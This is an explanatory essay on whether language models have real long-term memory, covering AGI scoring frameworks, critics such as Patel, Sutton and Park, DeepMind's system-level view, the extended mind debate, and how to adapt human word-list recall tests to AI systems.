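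The zero for storage causes a problem in this calculation. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A different tiny number would give a different result, so the 24% depends partly on this choice. Fourati also works out a profile labelled "GPT-6?", in which storage rises from 0% to 30% and nothing else changes. The new measure rises substantially, while the ordinary average would rise by only 3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about averages. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a zero for storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

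The published zero therefore applies to GPT-4 and GPT-5, and does not directly measure the memory of the systems people use in December 2026. If evaluators repeated the test under the stricter reading, any model with frozen weights would also score zero, however much it had improved at mathematics or programming. The score could rise only if a developer let the weights change after release, or if the evaluators counted the product's own memory as part of the system.

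## The case that models lack real memory and that progress depends on it

ChatGPT would probably have earned a few points for storage if the evaluators had counted its saved notes. Many researchers think the evaluators were right not to count them, because notes and long context windows hide models' lack of real memory. These researchers also think AI will remain limited until models gain that ability.

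### Workarounds and the weakest part

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. A common example is pasting an entire codebase into the context window, which uses working memory in place of long-term storage. They object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task builds on days or weeks of experience.

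Arithmetic supports their point about computation. If two days of non-stop reading come to 720,000 words, a week comes to 2.52 million, or 3.5 times as much. With standard attention, processing that much more text takes about 12 times as much computation. An employee who has been in a job for a year can use what they learned from the year's correspondence without rereading all of it each day.

Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, which uses document search to fill the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses in the model, which can't reliably recall what its own weights contain and has no store of private experience that it can keep up to date. They accept that retrieval can work on private documents too, but they consider it a database lookup and no substitute for "holistic, integrated memory". They don't explain what integrated memory would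 add. It could plausibly help the model generalise. A search can retrieve fifty corrections that an editor made to earlier drafts, but it doesn't infer the editor's taste from them.

They also compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which the weakest components limit however good the others are. The system they warn about, which scores 90% overall and zero for storage, must have full marks for the other nine abilities. It would reason, see and calculate as well as the framework can measure, but its users would still have to brief it from the beginning in every session.

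Taken literally, the comparison proves too much. If the weakest part set the level of the whole, capability would be

C = min(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be equally capable, at zero. A more defensible version takes the minimum only over the abilities that a particular task requires. Proving a theorem in one sitting may need no storage at all, while looking after a client's accounts for a year needs a lot. How much a missing memory matters then depends on how much work is of the second sort. Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to measure this, and they caution that their score does not directly predict automation.

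### Why Patel still hired a human editor

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes an argument about work in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He says he spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools to help produce the show. He asked the models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips for social media and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained jobs with text as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10.

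Patel thinks people's usefulness at work comes less from raw intelligence than from building up context, examining their own failures and finding small improvements as they practise. A model may start out better than the average person at a task, but it does not improve with practice. The user can reword the instructions, but in his experience this produces nothing like the improvement a human employee makes.

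Patel asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by this method. A student starts to play, and the teacher sends the student away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student learns the instrument. Developers can also improve a model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned a reward more likely, but someone has to build a practice environment for each subtask. His human editors improved without such environments, by noticing what worked with the audience and thinking about it.

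So a model may do many parts of a job tolerably and still be unable to hold the job. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite Patel's transcripts, but it couldn't learn his preferences over time, and he kept paying a person to rewrite them.

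When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote them and told the model bluntly that its version had failed, its next suggestions were good. The model seemed to have picked up some of his style, but it lost this when the session ended. Summaries helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement that he and it had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel expects summaries to work even less well outside software, where more of the know-how is hard to put into words.

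These are one person's trials of models from early 2025, and he graded the results himself. He doesn't report the obvious comparison, which is giving a model an organised file of his past corrections. The saxophone example also makes the case look stronger than it is, because hardly anyone learns a physical skill from text, but publishers have long taught editors partly through style guides.

In a reply included in a copy of the essay credited to Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks the gap between people and AI systems is one of degree. In his view, people notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much as reinforcement learning does, while AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. He guesses that fairly simple fine-tuning would fix Patel's editing problem, and that something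 other than learning holds the models back on most useful tasks. Patel explains well why editing stayed with his editors, but he would need evidence from other jobs to extend that explanation to most office work, and he doesn't provide any.

### A world too large to learn in advance

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that developers could not solve Patel's difficulty by training a model for each job before releasing it, however much training they gave it. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student, founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it at a seminar in March 2023, and the research institute Amii (2023) summarised it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent.

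*Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, explains why agents must keep learning. The world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other, so no agent can hold a complete picture of its surroundings. It has to use approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in, so it must learn again when it moves to another part. Sutton thinks computer-generated training data can't solve this, because any program that produces such data describes a tiny world that leaves out, for example, what other people are thinking.

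Their interviewer pointed out that assistants already save memories about their users. Sutton replied that "their weights never change". Javed accepts that context alters a model's behaviour but thinks the weights must also be able to change. He gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because they relied on that sense to do it. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Javed wants models that can similarly replace something that was true for twenty years but no longer is.

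Javed does recognise one existing form of continual learning, in which the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from large numbers of users. But because the model also learns from everyone else's habits, it is hard for one person to teach it something specific. He would rather each user could teach their own copy.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, give the hypothesis a mathematical form. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. They then give the agent a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that grows more complex but that the agent can still predict from its past experience. In their experiments it amounts to

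interactivity = (prediction error if learning stops) − (prediction error if learning continues)

An agent that stops learning scores zero on this measure, so it can't be doing as well as possible. But the measure rewards continual learning by design, so the result doesn't show that an agent must keep learning to do someone's accounts.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models trained on different data converge on the same picture of reality. If that is correct, an agent trained in rich enough simulations should cope with the real world without further learning. Javed and Sutton expect their big world hypothesis to hold even as computers get faster, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to learn.

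The big world argument is convincing about particular facts. No training set could have included the news that one user's deadline had moved, and a general understanding of the world wouldn't reveal it. But a line in a file is enough to record the new date. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed need cases like the relearned walk, where the agent has to acquire a skill that no note could convey.

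### Nothing that works like sleep

In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares a waking day to a context window filling up. He suggests that the brain distils the day into its weights during sleep. A language model has no such phase. Karpathy can find rough counterparts in a model for several parts of the brain, but asks "where's the hippocampus?" He would like a model to review what happened, generate practice material from it and train on the result, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each user.

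Patel offered a calculation that shows how differently the two existing kinds of memory work. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a version with 70 billion weights, and its training text ran to about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the space available for each token of training text is

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

When the same model reads a token in its context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary data for it, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection", while the model can access its context directly. But the context is temporary, and the model has no process for turning its detailed memory of it into lasting knowledge in the weights. Karpathy doesn't regard this as the only obstacle, since he also thought the agents of 2025 lacked intelligence, handled images and sound poorly and couldn't operate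 a computer well enough.

In the position paper *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, Park (2026) argues that more training of the usual kind would not fill the gap. Park calls memory for facts and events explicit and memory for skills and habits implicit. Park classes everything a language model learns as implicit, even facts, because the model learns gradually from prediction errors and spreads what it learns across many weights. Explicit memory can record an event after a single exposure by linking things that occurred together. Park argues that long-term planning, logical reasoning and awareness of what one knows all rely on explicit memory.

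The point about errors rules out ordinary training. In the formula for a training step, the weights move only if there is an error to reduce, so a perfectly predicted event would leave no trace. People can remember a dinner that went exactly as they expected. Park therefore requires that the change to memory, ΔM, should not depend directly on the prediction p or its error e:

∇ₚ,ₑ ΔM = 0

In the proposed design, each experience activates a few units out of a very large number, and the system strengthens the links between units that are active together. Suppose that meeting Ana, a botanist who plays the accordion, activates one unit for her name, one for her job and one for her instrument. After that single meeting, hearing her name would reactivate the other two units.

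Park also considers external notes inadequate, for three reasons. The system must record or discard a detail immediately, often before anyone can tell whether it will matter. It would have to turn a constant stream of sights and sounds into text. And the model has no information about what the notes contain until a search puts them into the context window. The last point is a real difference from human memory, since people often know that they know something before they can recall it. The first is weaker, because a product can save whole conversations and sort through them later.

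Park cites patients with damage to the hippocampus, including H.M., as evidence that higher abilities depend on explicit memory. Such damage can impair planning and the ability to imagine future events. But H.M.'s intellect was otherwise intact, and GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. Both cases count against the claim that reasoning depends on explicit memory. Park replies that a model can read more than a person could in a lifetime and try a problem any number of times, so it can get much further on habit alone than people can. This works best where answers are easy to check, as with formal proofs.

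That explanation is reasonable, but in giving it Park concedes that a system can do a great deal of reasoning without explicit memory. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because Park would attribute many future successes to wider training. Park suggests one good test, which is to train a model on no multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply.

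### Three claims that often appear together

These writers all think that models lack something, but they combine three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that context windows and external stores don't amount to memory. The second is that a model must change its weights to have memory. The third is that models can't become generally capable until they have memory.

Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, emphasize the last two. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they present memory as a bigger bottleneck in AI than raw intelligence, and propose to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Like Sutton and Javed, they have a company built on this view.

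| | Are context and stores enough? | Must the weights change? | Does general capability wait on this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, they are workarounds | Perhaps, through an added module | Yes, perhaps more than on anything else |
| Patel | No, summaries lose too much | He leaves the method open | Yes, for much office work |
| Sutton and Javed | No, though context helps | Yes | Yes, and on abstraction and planning too |
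| Karpathy | No, context is working memory | Yes, perhaps only a small part of them | It is one of several obstacles |
| Park | No | Ordinary weight training won't do; a separate memory is needed | Yes |
| Biderman and Lin | No, knowledge belongs in the weights | Yes | Yes |

Park shows that someone can reject notes as memory without wanting to retrain the weights. Notes may also not be memory in a psychologist's sense but still be good enough for most work, in which case models could become more capable without real memory. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim about capability is partly a matter of definition. They made storage a tenth of general intelligence, so a system without it can't score more than 90%, whatever it can do. Patel's claim is easier to test because it is about which jobs a model can hold.

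Even people who agree that memory is a bottleneck disagree about how hard it will be to remove. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all the other gaps between GPT-5 and general intelligence. They are least certain about storage, which they think needs more than that, though a "standard breakthrough" will probably be enough. They mean an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which learned to work through problems at length before answering, and smaller than the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Javed expects to have to start again with a new model, because it would have to learn how to learn from the beginning of its training. He doubts that developers can apply Oak Lab's methods to an existing one.

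## The case that memory belongs to the whole system

Sutton, Park and the other critics of notes and long contexts want to know what changes inside a model when it learns. An evaluator could instead tell a system something on Monday and check on Friday whether the system can use it, regardless of whether the information was stored in the weights or in a text file. On this view, memory belongs to everything that helps produce the answer, including the software around the model.

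### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind takes this approach in its own framework for measuring how close AI systems are to general intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The framework lists ten faculties, though not the same ten as Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Evaluators would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report what percentage of those adults each system beats.

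The framework covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how. Burnell and colleagues point out that psychologists' terms "long-term memory" and "short-term memory" refer to mechanisms in the human brain, which may have no counterpart in a machine. So they would rather measure how much information a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. A file that preserves a fact for a year would do well on duration.

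They also treat learning, which is acquiring knowledge or skill, as a separate faculty from memory, which is keeping it. Suppose a user tells an assistant that a deadline has moved to 15 March. The assistant has failed to learn if it gives the old date in its next reply, but it has failed to remember if it gives the new date all afternoon and the old one the next morning. A frozen model often fails only at remembering, and a single score of zero for storage doesn't show that. Burnell and colleagues admit that the two faculties may be hard to separate in practice. Their list of memory abilities also includes discarding outdated information and remembering to do something at the right time, and none of the nine storage tasks tests either ability directly.

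They don't claim that today's systems have adequate memory. In a footnote, they note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that "truly robust and adaptive behavior" requires learning and retaining new knowledge and skills over time. They list learning among the areas that lack good tests. They publish no scores for real systems, only three invented profiles to show what results might look like.

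### Testing the system with its tools

Evaluators used to test a particular version of a model. Products now come with instructions, tools and sometimes other AI systems to call on, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole, "including any built-in tools or modules". One reason is that outsiders often can't see how a product works inside, and its parts may be hard to separate. Results for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has specialised modules too.

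The argument about use is the most persuasive. A firm choosing an assistant wants to know whether it will remember the firm's clients, and a score of zero for a configuration that nobody buys won't help the firm decide. The comparison with the brain is weaker, because it shows that an intelligent system can have parts but not which parts to count. The term "built-in" clearly covers the memory feature in ChatGPT, but whether it covers a folder of notes that one user has set up is more uncertain.

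The drawback is that a model's score then depends on the harness around it. Burnell and colleagues concede this, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If two companies ran the same model, one with a good notes system and the other with none, it would get two different memory scores.

Tools can also make a test measure the wrong ability. If a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event measures how well it searches. That objection applies less easily to a notes file because, unlike search results, which other people wrote, the file holds only what the system itself came across in an earlier session.

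Burnell and colleagues want the people in the comparison group to have, at a minimum, the same tools as the AI system. In a memory test, if the system has a notes file, each person should have a notebook. An adult with a notebook can reproduce a phone number or a list of 20 words after two days or two years, so nearly everyone would get full marks. Evaluators would need tasks in which it is hard to decide what to write down and to find it again.

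### Otto's notebook

Since Andy Clark and David Chalmers published *The Extended Mind* in 1998, philosophers have argued about whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and sets off too.

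Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because the entry in his notebook plays the same role as her memory. The entry was there before he needed it and, together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains why he walks to 53rd Street. Their general principle is that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

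Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant, can easily get information from it, and trusts what he finds as people normally trust their own memories. Their argument therefore doesn't extend to every book a person might open. They also consider requiring that Otto consciously accepted the information at some point and wrote it down for that reason, but they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

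The main objection to Clark and Chalmers is that they confuse depending on something with being partly made of it. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa call this the coupling-constitution fallacy in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). A kidney can't filter blood unless the heart pumps it, but the heart does no filtering. In the same way, Otto may depend on his notebook to reach the museum even though only his brain remembers anything.

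Robert Rupert had argued in 2004 that notebooks also lack the detailed features of human memory. For example, people tend to recall material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, whereas a notebook preserves both equally well. Defenders of Clark and Chalmers reply that a creature without these quirks could still have a memory. That seems right, and it would be odd to require them of a machine.

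DeepMind's recommendation holds whichever side of this argument is right. An evaluator can test Otto together with his notebook, because he always carries it, without taking a position on where his mind ends. Clark and Chalmers's conditions can still help the evaluator decide which stores belong to a system and which are just things it can look up.

### A notes file as a notebook

An assistant's software might keep a file of notes about each user and copy it into the context window at the start of each session. That file would be at least as constant as Otto's notebook, which he could forget to take with him. But users may be able to switch the file off, and another application might run the same model without one. The same model can therefore meet the condition in one product but not in another.

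A model can easily access its notes while the whole file fits in the context window. Once the file is too long, the model has to search it and, as Park complains, has no information about what the notes contain until a search finds them. Otto is better off because he remembers that he owns a notebook and roughly what he puts in it. A short index that the software always loads would give a model much the same knowledge of its notes.

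Trust is a more awkward condition, because a system can rely on its records too readily. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on continual learning, compares language models to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The article presents him as someone who can't really learn: "All he can do is check his notes." Yet his tattoos meet the conditions of availability, access and trust at least as well as Otto's notebook does. They also show the danger of too much trust, since Leonard deliberately records a misleading clue, forgets doing so and later acts on it.

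A model that accepts whatever its file contains could likewise act on an old deadline, or on a false line that someone else planted. Clark and Chalmers's optional condition would exclude the planted line, because the system never accepted it. Designers have a practical reason to require this condition even if philosophers decide it is unnecessary.

A well-made notes file could meet all these conditions for facts. But Otto's case is about a belief about an address, and it gives us no reason to think a notebook can hold a skill. It also doesn't rebut Javed's example of people relearning to walk.

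### Learning from context and good records

A notes file might do most of what people want memory for, even if it isn't strictly memory. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that context and stored memories "can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes". Several better-known writers have defended similar views, mostly in reply to Patel's essay about his human editors.

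Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to it in an interview released in July 2025, Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He began by supposing that nobody ever solves continual learning. A Nobel Prize winner in biology who couldn't absorb any new information would be limited, he said, but ten million of them would still make many breakthroughs. However, if none of them could absorb anything new, none could build on another's findings, so each discovery would have to be within reach of one mind starting from what it already knew. To build on earlier discoveries, they would need at least to be able to read one another's notes.

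Amodei then pointed out that models do absorb information within the context window. He saw no reason why a window couldn't hold 100 million words, which he put at roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That looks too low for a lifetime, because over 70 years it comes to fewer than 4,000 words a day, or less than half an hour of speech. But 100 million words would cover much of what anyone reads while learning a job, since reading them at 250 words a minute would take over three years of eight-hour working days. He thought learning within the window would fill many of the gaps left by frozen weights, but "not all the gaps".

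He went further in a February 2026 interview with Patel, describing in-context learning as like learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". He gave the example of programming, where an engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into the context window and starts work. Amodei said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that this supports his point, because reading the code gave the model everything a person would have had to learn on the job.

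Both of them have a point, but they disagree about how much of other jobs is written down or could be. When Patel asked about his video editors, who learn his tastes and his audience's over many months, Amodei described a future system that would study his old interviews, the history of edits and viewers' reactions. It would also ask him and his staff questions, which would create many of the missing records. Amodei guessed that such a system was one to three years away. His company, Anthropic, sells models with frozen weights, so he has an interest in thinking that they are enough, although he also said that it was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

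In August 2025, Nathan Lambert called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" in his AI newsletter, *Interconnects*. He thought Patel found his tools disappointing because hardly anyone has collected the context of their job in a form that a model can read. Lambert used GPT-5 Pro to estimate that everything published in *Interconnects* came to only 500,000 tokens. That would have fitted into an existing context window, but he had never tried it. He expected products to manage such context better in 2026, and in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation by 2027. He doubted that the result would work the way human learning does, and didn't think it needed to.

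Lambert concedes that without memory features, current language models are "hopeless at solving continual learning". He therefore agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the bare model, but disagrees about whether it is what matters. He also accepts that harder work, such as original research in biology, may require behaviour that a model has to learn through training, however much context it has.

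In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests remedies for Patel's complaints. Patel could start every session with a curated set of the paragraphs he has rewritten, so that the model keeps the style it picked up from them. A programmer could explain the reason for an improvement in a code comment, which Claude Code would see before changing anything, so that it doesn't undo the improvement.

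He also questions the saxophone comparison. A teacher can return a model to exactly the state it was in before it failed, which is impossible with a human student, and so can try any number of instructions on it. Companies may spend years training an employee, and Mowshowitz thinks Patel's hundred hours were very little compared with the work someone could put into a model for one job.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that continual learning is "not solved… yet", that memory features and small add-ons to the weights can teach preferences but don't allow radical changes, and that he doesn't know whether the code comments would work. Lambert hadn't tested his proposal either, and Amodei's best evidence comes from programming, where the records already existed. Together they make a good case that Patel gave up on notes too early, but they don't show that notes would have let him replace his editors.

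Someone can also accept Patel's view of the problem and Lambert's view of the solution. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* roughly does this. It argues that language models will probably need continual learning to be truly useful economically, and that extremely long contexts are one way to attempt it. On this view, continual learning may well be essential even if it doesn't require changing the weights.

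### Scoring the same model with a notes file

The storage score depends heavily on which tasks are tested. Of its 10 points, 6 are for tasks that a text file could support. The other 4 are for matching names to faces or voices, recalling a film and redrawing a diagram. If evaluators counted the file as part of the system, and GPT-5 passed every text task with its help, it would earn those 6 points.

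| Assessed system | Storage (out of 10) | Total (out of 100) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 57 | 16% |
| GPT-5 with a text file, passing every text task | 6 | 63 | 58% |
| GPT-5 with a store for images, sound and video too, passing every task | 10 | 67 | 61% |

The 16% is Fourati's figure, which uses an arbitrary value in place of the zero. The other two means follow from the scores Hendrycks and colleagues published. GPT-5's weights are identical in all three rows. Adding the text file raises the ordinary total by 6 points but more than triples the geometric mean, so the decision matters most to people who think general intelligence requires balance.

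The 6 is the most that a text file could earn, and we can see what might reduce it by writing out the steps. Let m be the material from the first session, W the process that writes notes about it, and R the process that finds the relevant ones when question q arrives. With θ for the weights, the probability of answer a is

p(a | R(W(m), q), q; θ)

The answer can depend on m only through what W saved and R found. If the software never recorded a friend's phone number, making θ more intelligent will not recover it.

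Even a full 6 wouldn't mean the system had learned as a person does. A system earns the same point for copying a limerick into a file and reading it back as for knowing it by heart. With the cipher, the model follows the steps in the file, but unless the notes improve, it will be no quicker or more accurate on the hundredth message than on the first. H.M., by contrast, got better at tracing with practice. The storage tasks don't measure whether a system gets better at its work, so we can't judge that from either the 0 or the 6.

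The higher score would still reflect a real gain, since a user who comes back after two days would get answers the bare model couldn't give. An evaluator could measure the gain by emptying the file and asking the same questions again.

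## What a fair delayed-recall test for a language model requires

One of the nine storage tasks that GPT-5 failed is recalling a word list, a test psychologists have given people since the 19th century. An evaluator can give the same 15 words to a person, a bare model and a model with a notes file, but copying the human procedure exactly will not measure the same thing in a model. The test works on people because hardly anyone can repeat 15 unrelated words after hearing them once, whereas a language model can.

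### Fifteen words, five readings

The Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test grew out of a 15-word list devised by the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède. *The Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test* (Loring, Saurman and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The examiner reads the same 15 unrelated words aloud five times, and after each reading the person repeats as many as possible in any order. The examiner then reads a second list of 15 words. The person recalls that list once, then recalls the first list without hearing it again. After about 30 minutes of other tests, such as repeating digits, the person recalls the first list once more. Finally, the person sees 30 words and picks out the 15 from the first list.

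American clinicians more often use the California Verbal Learning Test, in which the words are related in meaning. Loring and colleagues point out that patients can use these relationships to help them recall the words, which partly makes up for a weak memory.

Each stage says something different about the person. Alviarez-Schulze, Cattaneo and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and Normative Data of the Spanish Version*, tested 602 healthy adults aged 41 to 65, using a version without the second list. They recalled 6.3 words on average after the first reading, then 9.6, 11.3, 12.2 and 12.7. The first score mostly reflects attention and how much a person can hold in mind at once, while the rise from one reading to the next shows learning. *Understanding memory dynamics in stroke patients* expresses that rise as a ratio, in which I and V are the scores after the first and fifth readings:

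learning ratio = (V − I) / (15 − I)

For the Spanish averages, this is (12.73 − 6.26) / (15 − 6.26), or 0.74. By the fifth reading, people had learned about three quarters of the words they missed at first.

The delayed score shows how much of this they keep. The Spanish participants recalled 11.4 words after 20 to 25 minutes, about 11% fewer than at the end of learning. A low score can mean that someone learned little or forgot a lot, and the earlier scores help to tell which. *Forgetting is comparable between healthy young and old people* (Studer, Heinemann and colleagues, 2024) tested 236 adults on a Swiss adaptation. Those over 60 learned fewer words than those under 30 and recalled fewer at every later stage. But over the following week they lost 3.1 words, compared with 2.6 for the younger group, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for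 vocabulary and how much each person had learned.

A recognition test helps to identify a failure of retrieval. If a person can't recall a word but reliably picks it out from a page, some trace of it must have survived. Clinicians often take a large gap between recognition and recall as a sign that a patient has trouble retrieving memories, but such a gap is also common in healthy ageing. In Loring and colleagues' sample of 663 healthy Americans, people in their early fifties recognised 2.7 more words than they had recalled, and people in their early seventies recognised 4.7 more.

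| Participants | Recalled after 20–30 minutes | Recognised after 20–30 minutes | Recalled after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss study, aged 18–29 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Swiss study, aged 30–59 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Swiss study, aged 60–77 | 9.3 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Spanish study, aged 41–65 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| American study, aged 50–54 | 11.2 | 13.9 | Not tested |
| American study, aged 70–74 | 8.3 | 12.8 | Not tested |

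Examiners also count intrusions, words a person recalls that were never on the list. People make few of them, and the Spanish average was 0.67. False recognitions can be more frequent when a word is familiar from somewhere else. In the American study, 46% of participants remembered "face" from a different memory test they had taken earlier and wrongly picked it out as a word from this list.

### Would a person pass at 90%?

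Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard than these averages. Their set-recall task presents 10 to 20 words and asks for them after 48 hours' worth of experiences, and the system must reach 90% on two measures:

recall = correct words / words on the list

precision = correct words / (correct words + intrusions)

For a 15-word list, a pass takes at least 14 correct words and no more than one intrusion.

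Most people couldn't do that after half an hour. According to the Spanish percentile tables, a score of 14 after 20 to 25 minutes was at the 70th percentile for the strongest group, women aged 41 to 48 with at least 16 years of education. In nearly all the other groups, it was at the 80th or 90th percentile.

Direct measurements at 48 hours are harder to find. In *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits*, Wei, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) showed students four lists of 17 words, each list from one category such as kitchen utensils, with each word shown once for two seconds. Students who first recalled the lists alone remembered 40% of the words when tested again after five minutes, 33% after 48 hours and 27% after a week. The 48-hour score is far below 90%, but the comparison is harsh because 68 words is a lot to learn from a single showing.

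People had a better chance in the Swiss study, where they heard the 15 words five times. They weren't tested at 48 hours, but their scores then should fall between those at 30 minutes and at one week, which were 87% and 70% of the list for adults under 30. If scores were roughly normally distributed, about 40% of these young adults would have reached 14 words at 30 minutes and about 19% at one week. So even a typical young adult who had heard the list five times would probably fail. These figures may even overstate how well people would do, because the participants had already recalled the list several times, which tends to strengthen memory.

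The precision requirement is much closer to what people achieve. The Spanish researchers phoned 251 of their participants a week later. Those who had no warning of a memory test recalled a little over six words on average, and added about 0.7 that weren't on the list. That is a precision of about 90%, but a recall of only 42% or 43%.

Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence by the abilities of a well-educated adult, and the Spanish volunteers averaged 17 years of education. The 90% threshold for recall is therefore higher than the human standard it is meant to represent, at least when people hear the words only a few times and don't practise. The task description leaves out how often the evaluator may present the list and whether the system may rehearse it. Someone who went over 15 words every few hours for two days would very likely pass.

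A 90% threshold makes more sense as a product requirement. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks to be reminded of a grocery list, and an assistant that forgot a quarter of the items would be annoying. But people who need every item write a list, so the threshold is a standard for a person using written notes.

The paper scores induction, which is finding the rule behind a pattern, more fairly by comparing systems with people. A system gets no points below the human median, partial credit above it and full credit from the 90th percentile. Evaluators could score word lists the same way if they first tested people's recall after 48 hours, with the same number of readings. At present, a system that remembered 12 of the 15 words would get zero, even though it would probably be doing about as well as a young adult.

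### What has to change for a machine

A language model doesn't forget just because time passes, so the storage tasks measure delay by the number of experiences between learning and recall. In people, both the length of the delay and what happens during it matter. In *Autobiographical Thinking Interferes with Episodic Memory Consolidation*, participants remembered more of a word list when they rested quietly after learning it than when they searched pictures or thought about their past and future.

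For a machine, the delay therefore has to consist of a new session, other material or both. If the system keeps notes, the other material should pass through the same memory feature as the list, so that it also produces notes. Otherwise, the system only has to find a single file. Some of that material should be other word lists, for the same reason that the human test includes a second list. An assistant that has saved twenty shopping lists could easily make the "face" mistake, by returning real words from the wrong list.

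The words themselves must be new. The Rey test is in the public domain, and Loring and colleagues' article prints the whole list, which includes "drum", "curtain" and "bell". A model that met the list in training could recite it in a fresh session without remembering anything from the earlier one. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items for this reason. With word lists, an evaluator can simply draw 15 nouns at random each time. If there are 5,000 equally likely nouns to choose from, a model that names 15 of them without having seen the list will get an average of

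15 × 15 / 5,000 = 0.045

words right. Guessing works much better on lists built from categories, since anyone asked for kitchen utensils will think of a knife. Wei and colleagues left the five most typical members of each category off their lists, then counted how often people "recalled" them. When the researchers combined the answers of two people who had worked separately, the pair had produced 35% of these missing words on average. An evaluator who uses categories should therefore put the same questions to a copy of the system that never saw the list, and subtract its score.

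A warning about the test also affects a machine differently. Alviarez-Schulze and colleagues divided the people they phoned into three groups. Those who expected a call about general information recalled 6.5 words, and those who expected questions about the earlier session but not a memory test recalled 6.2. Those who knew they would have to recall the list managed 7.6, even though the researchers had asked them not to practise. The researchers also asked everyone whether they had rehearsed the words or written them down, and excluded five people who had practised.

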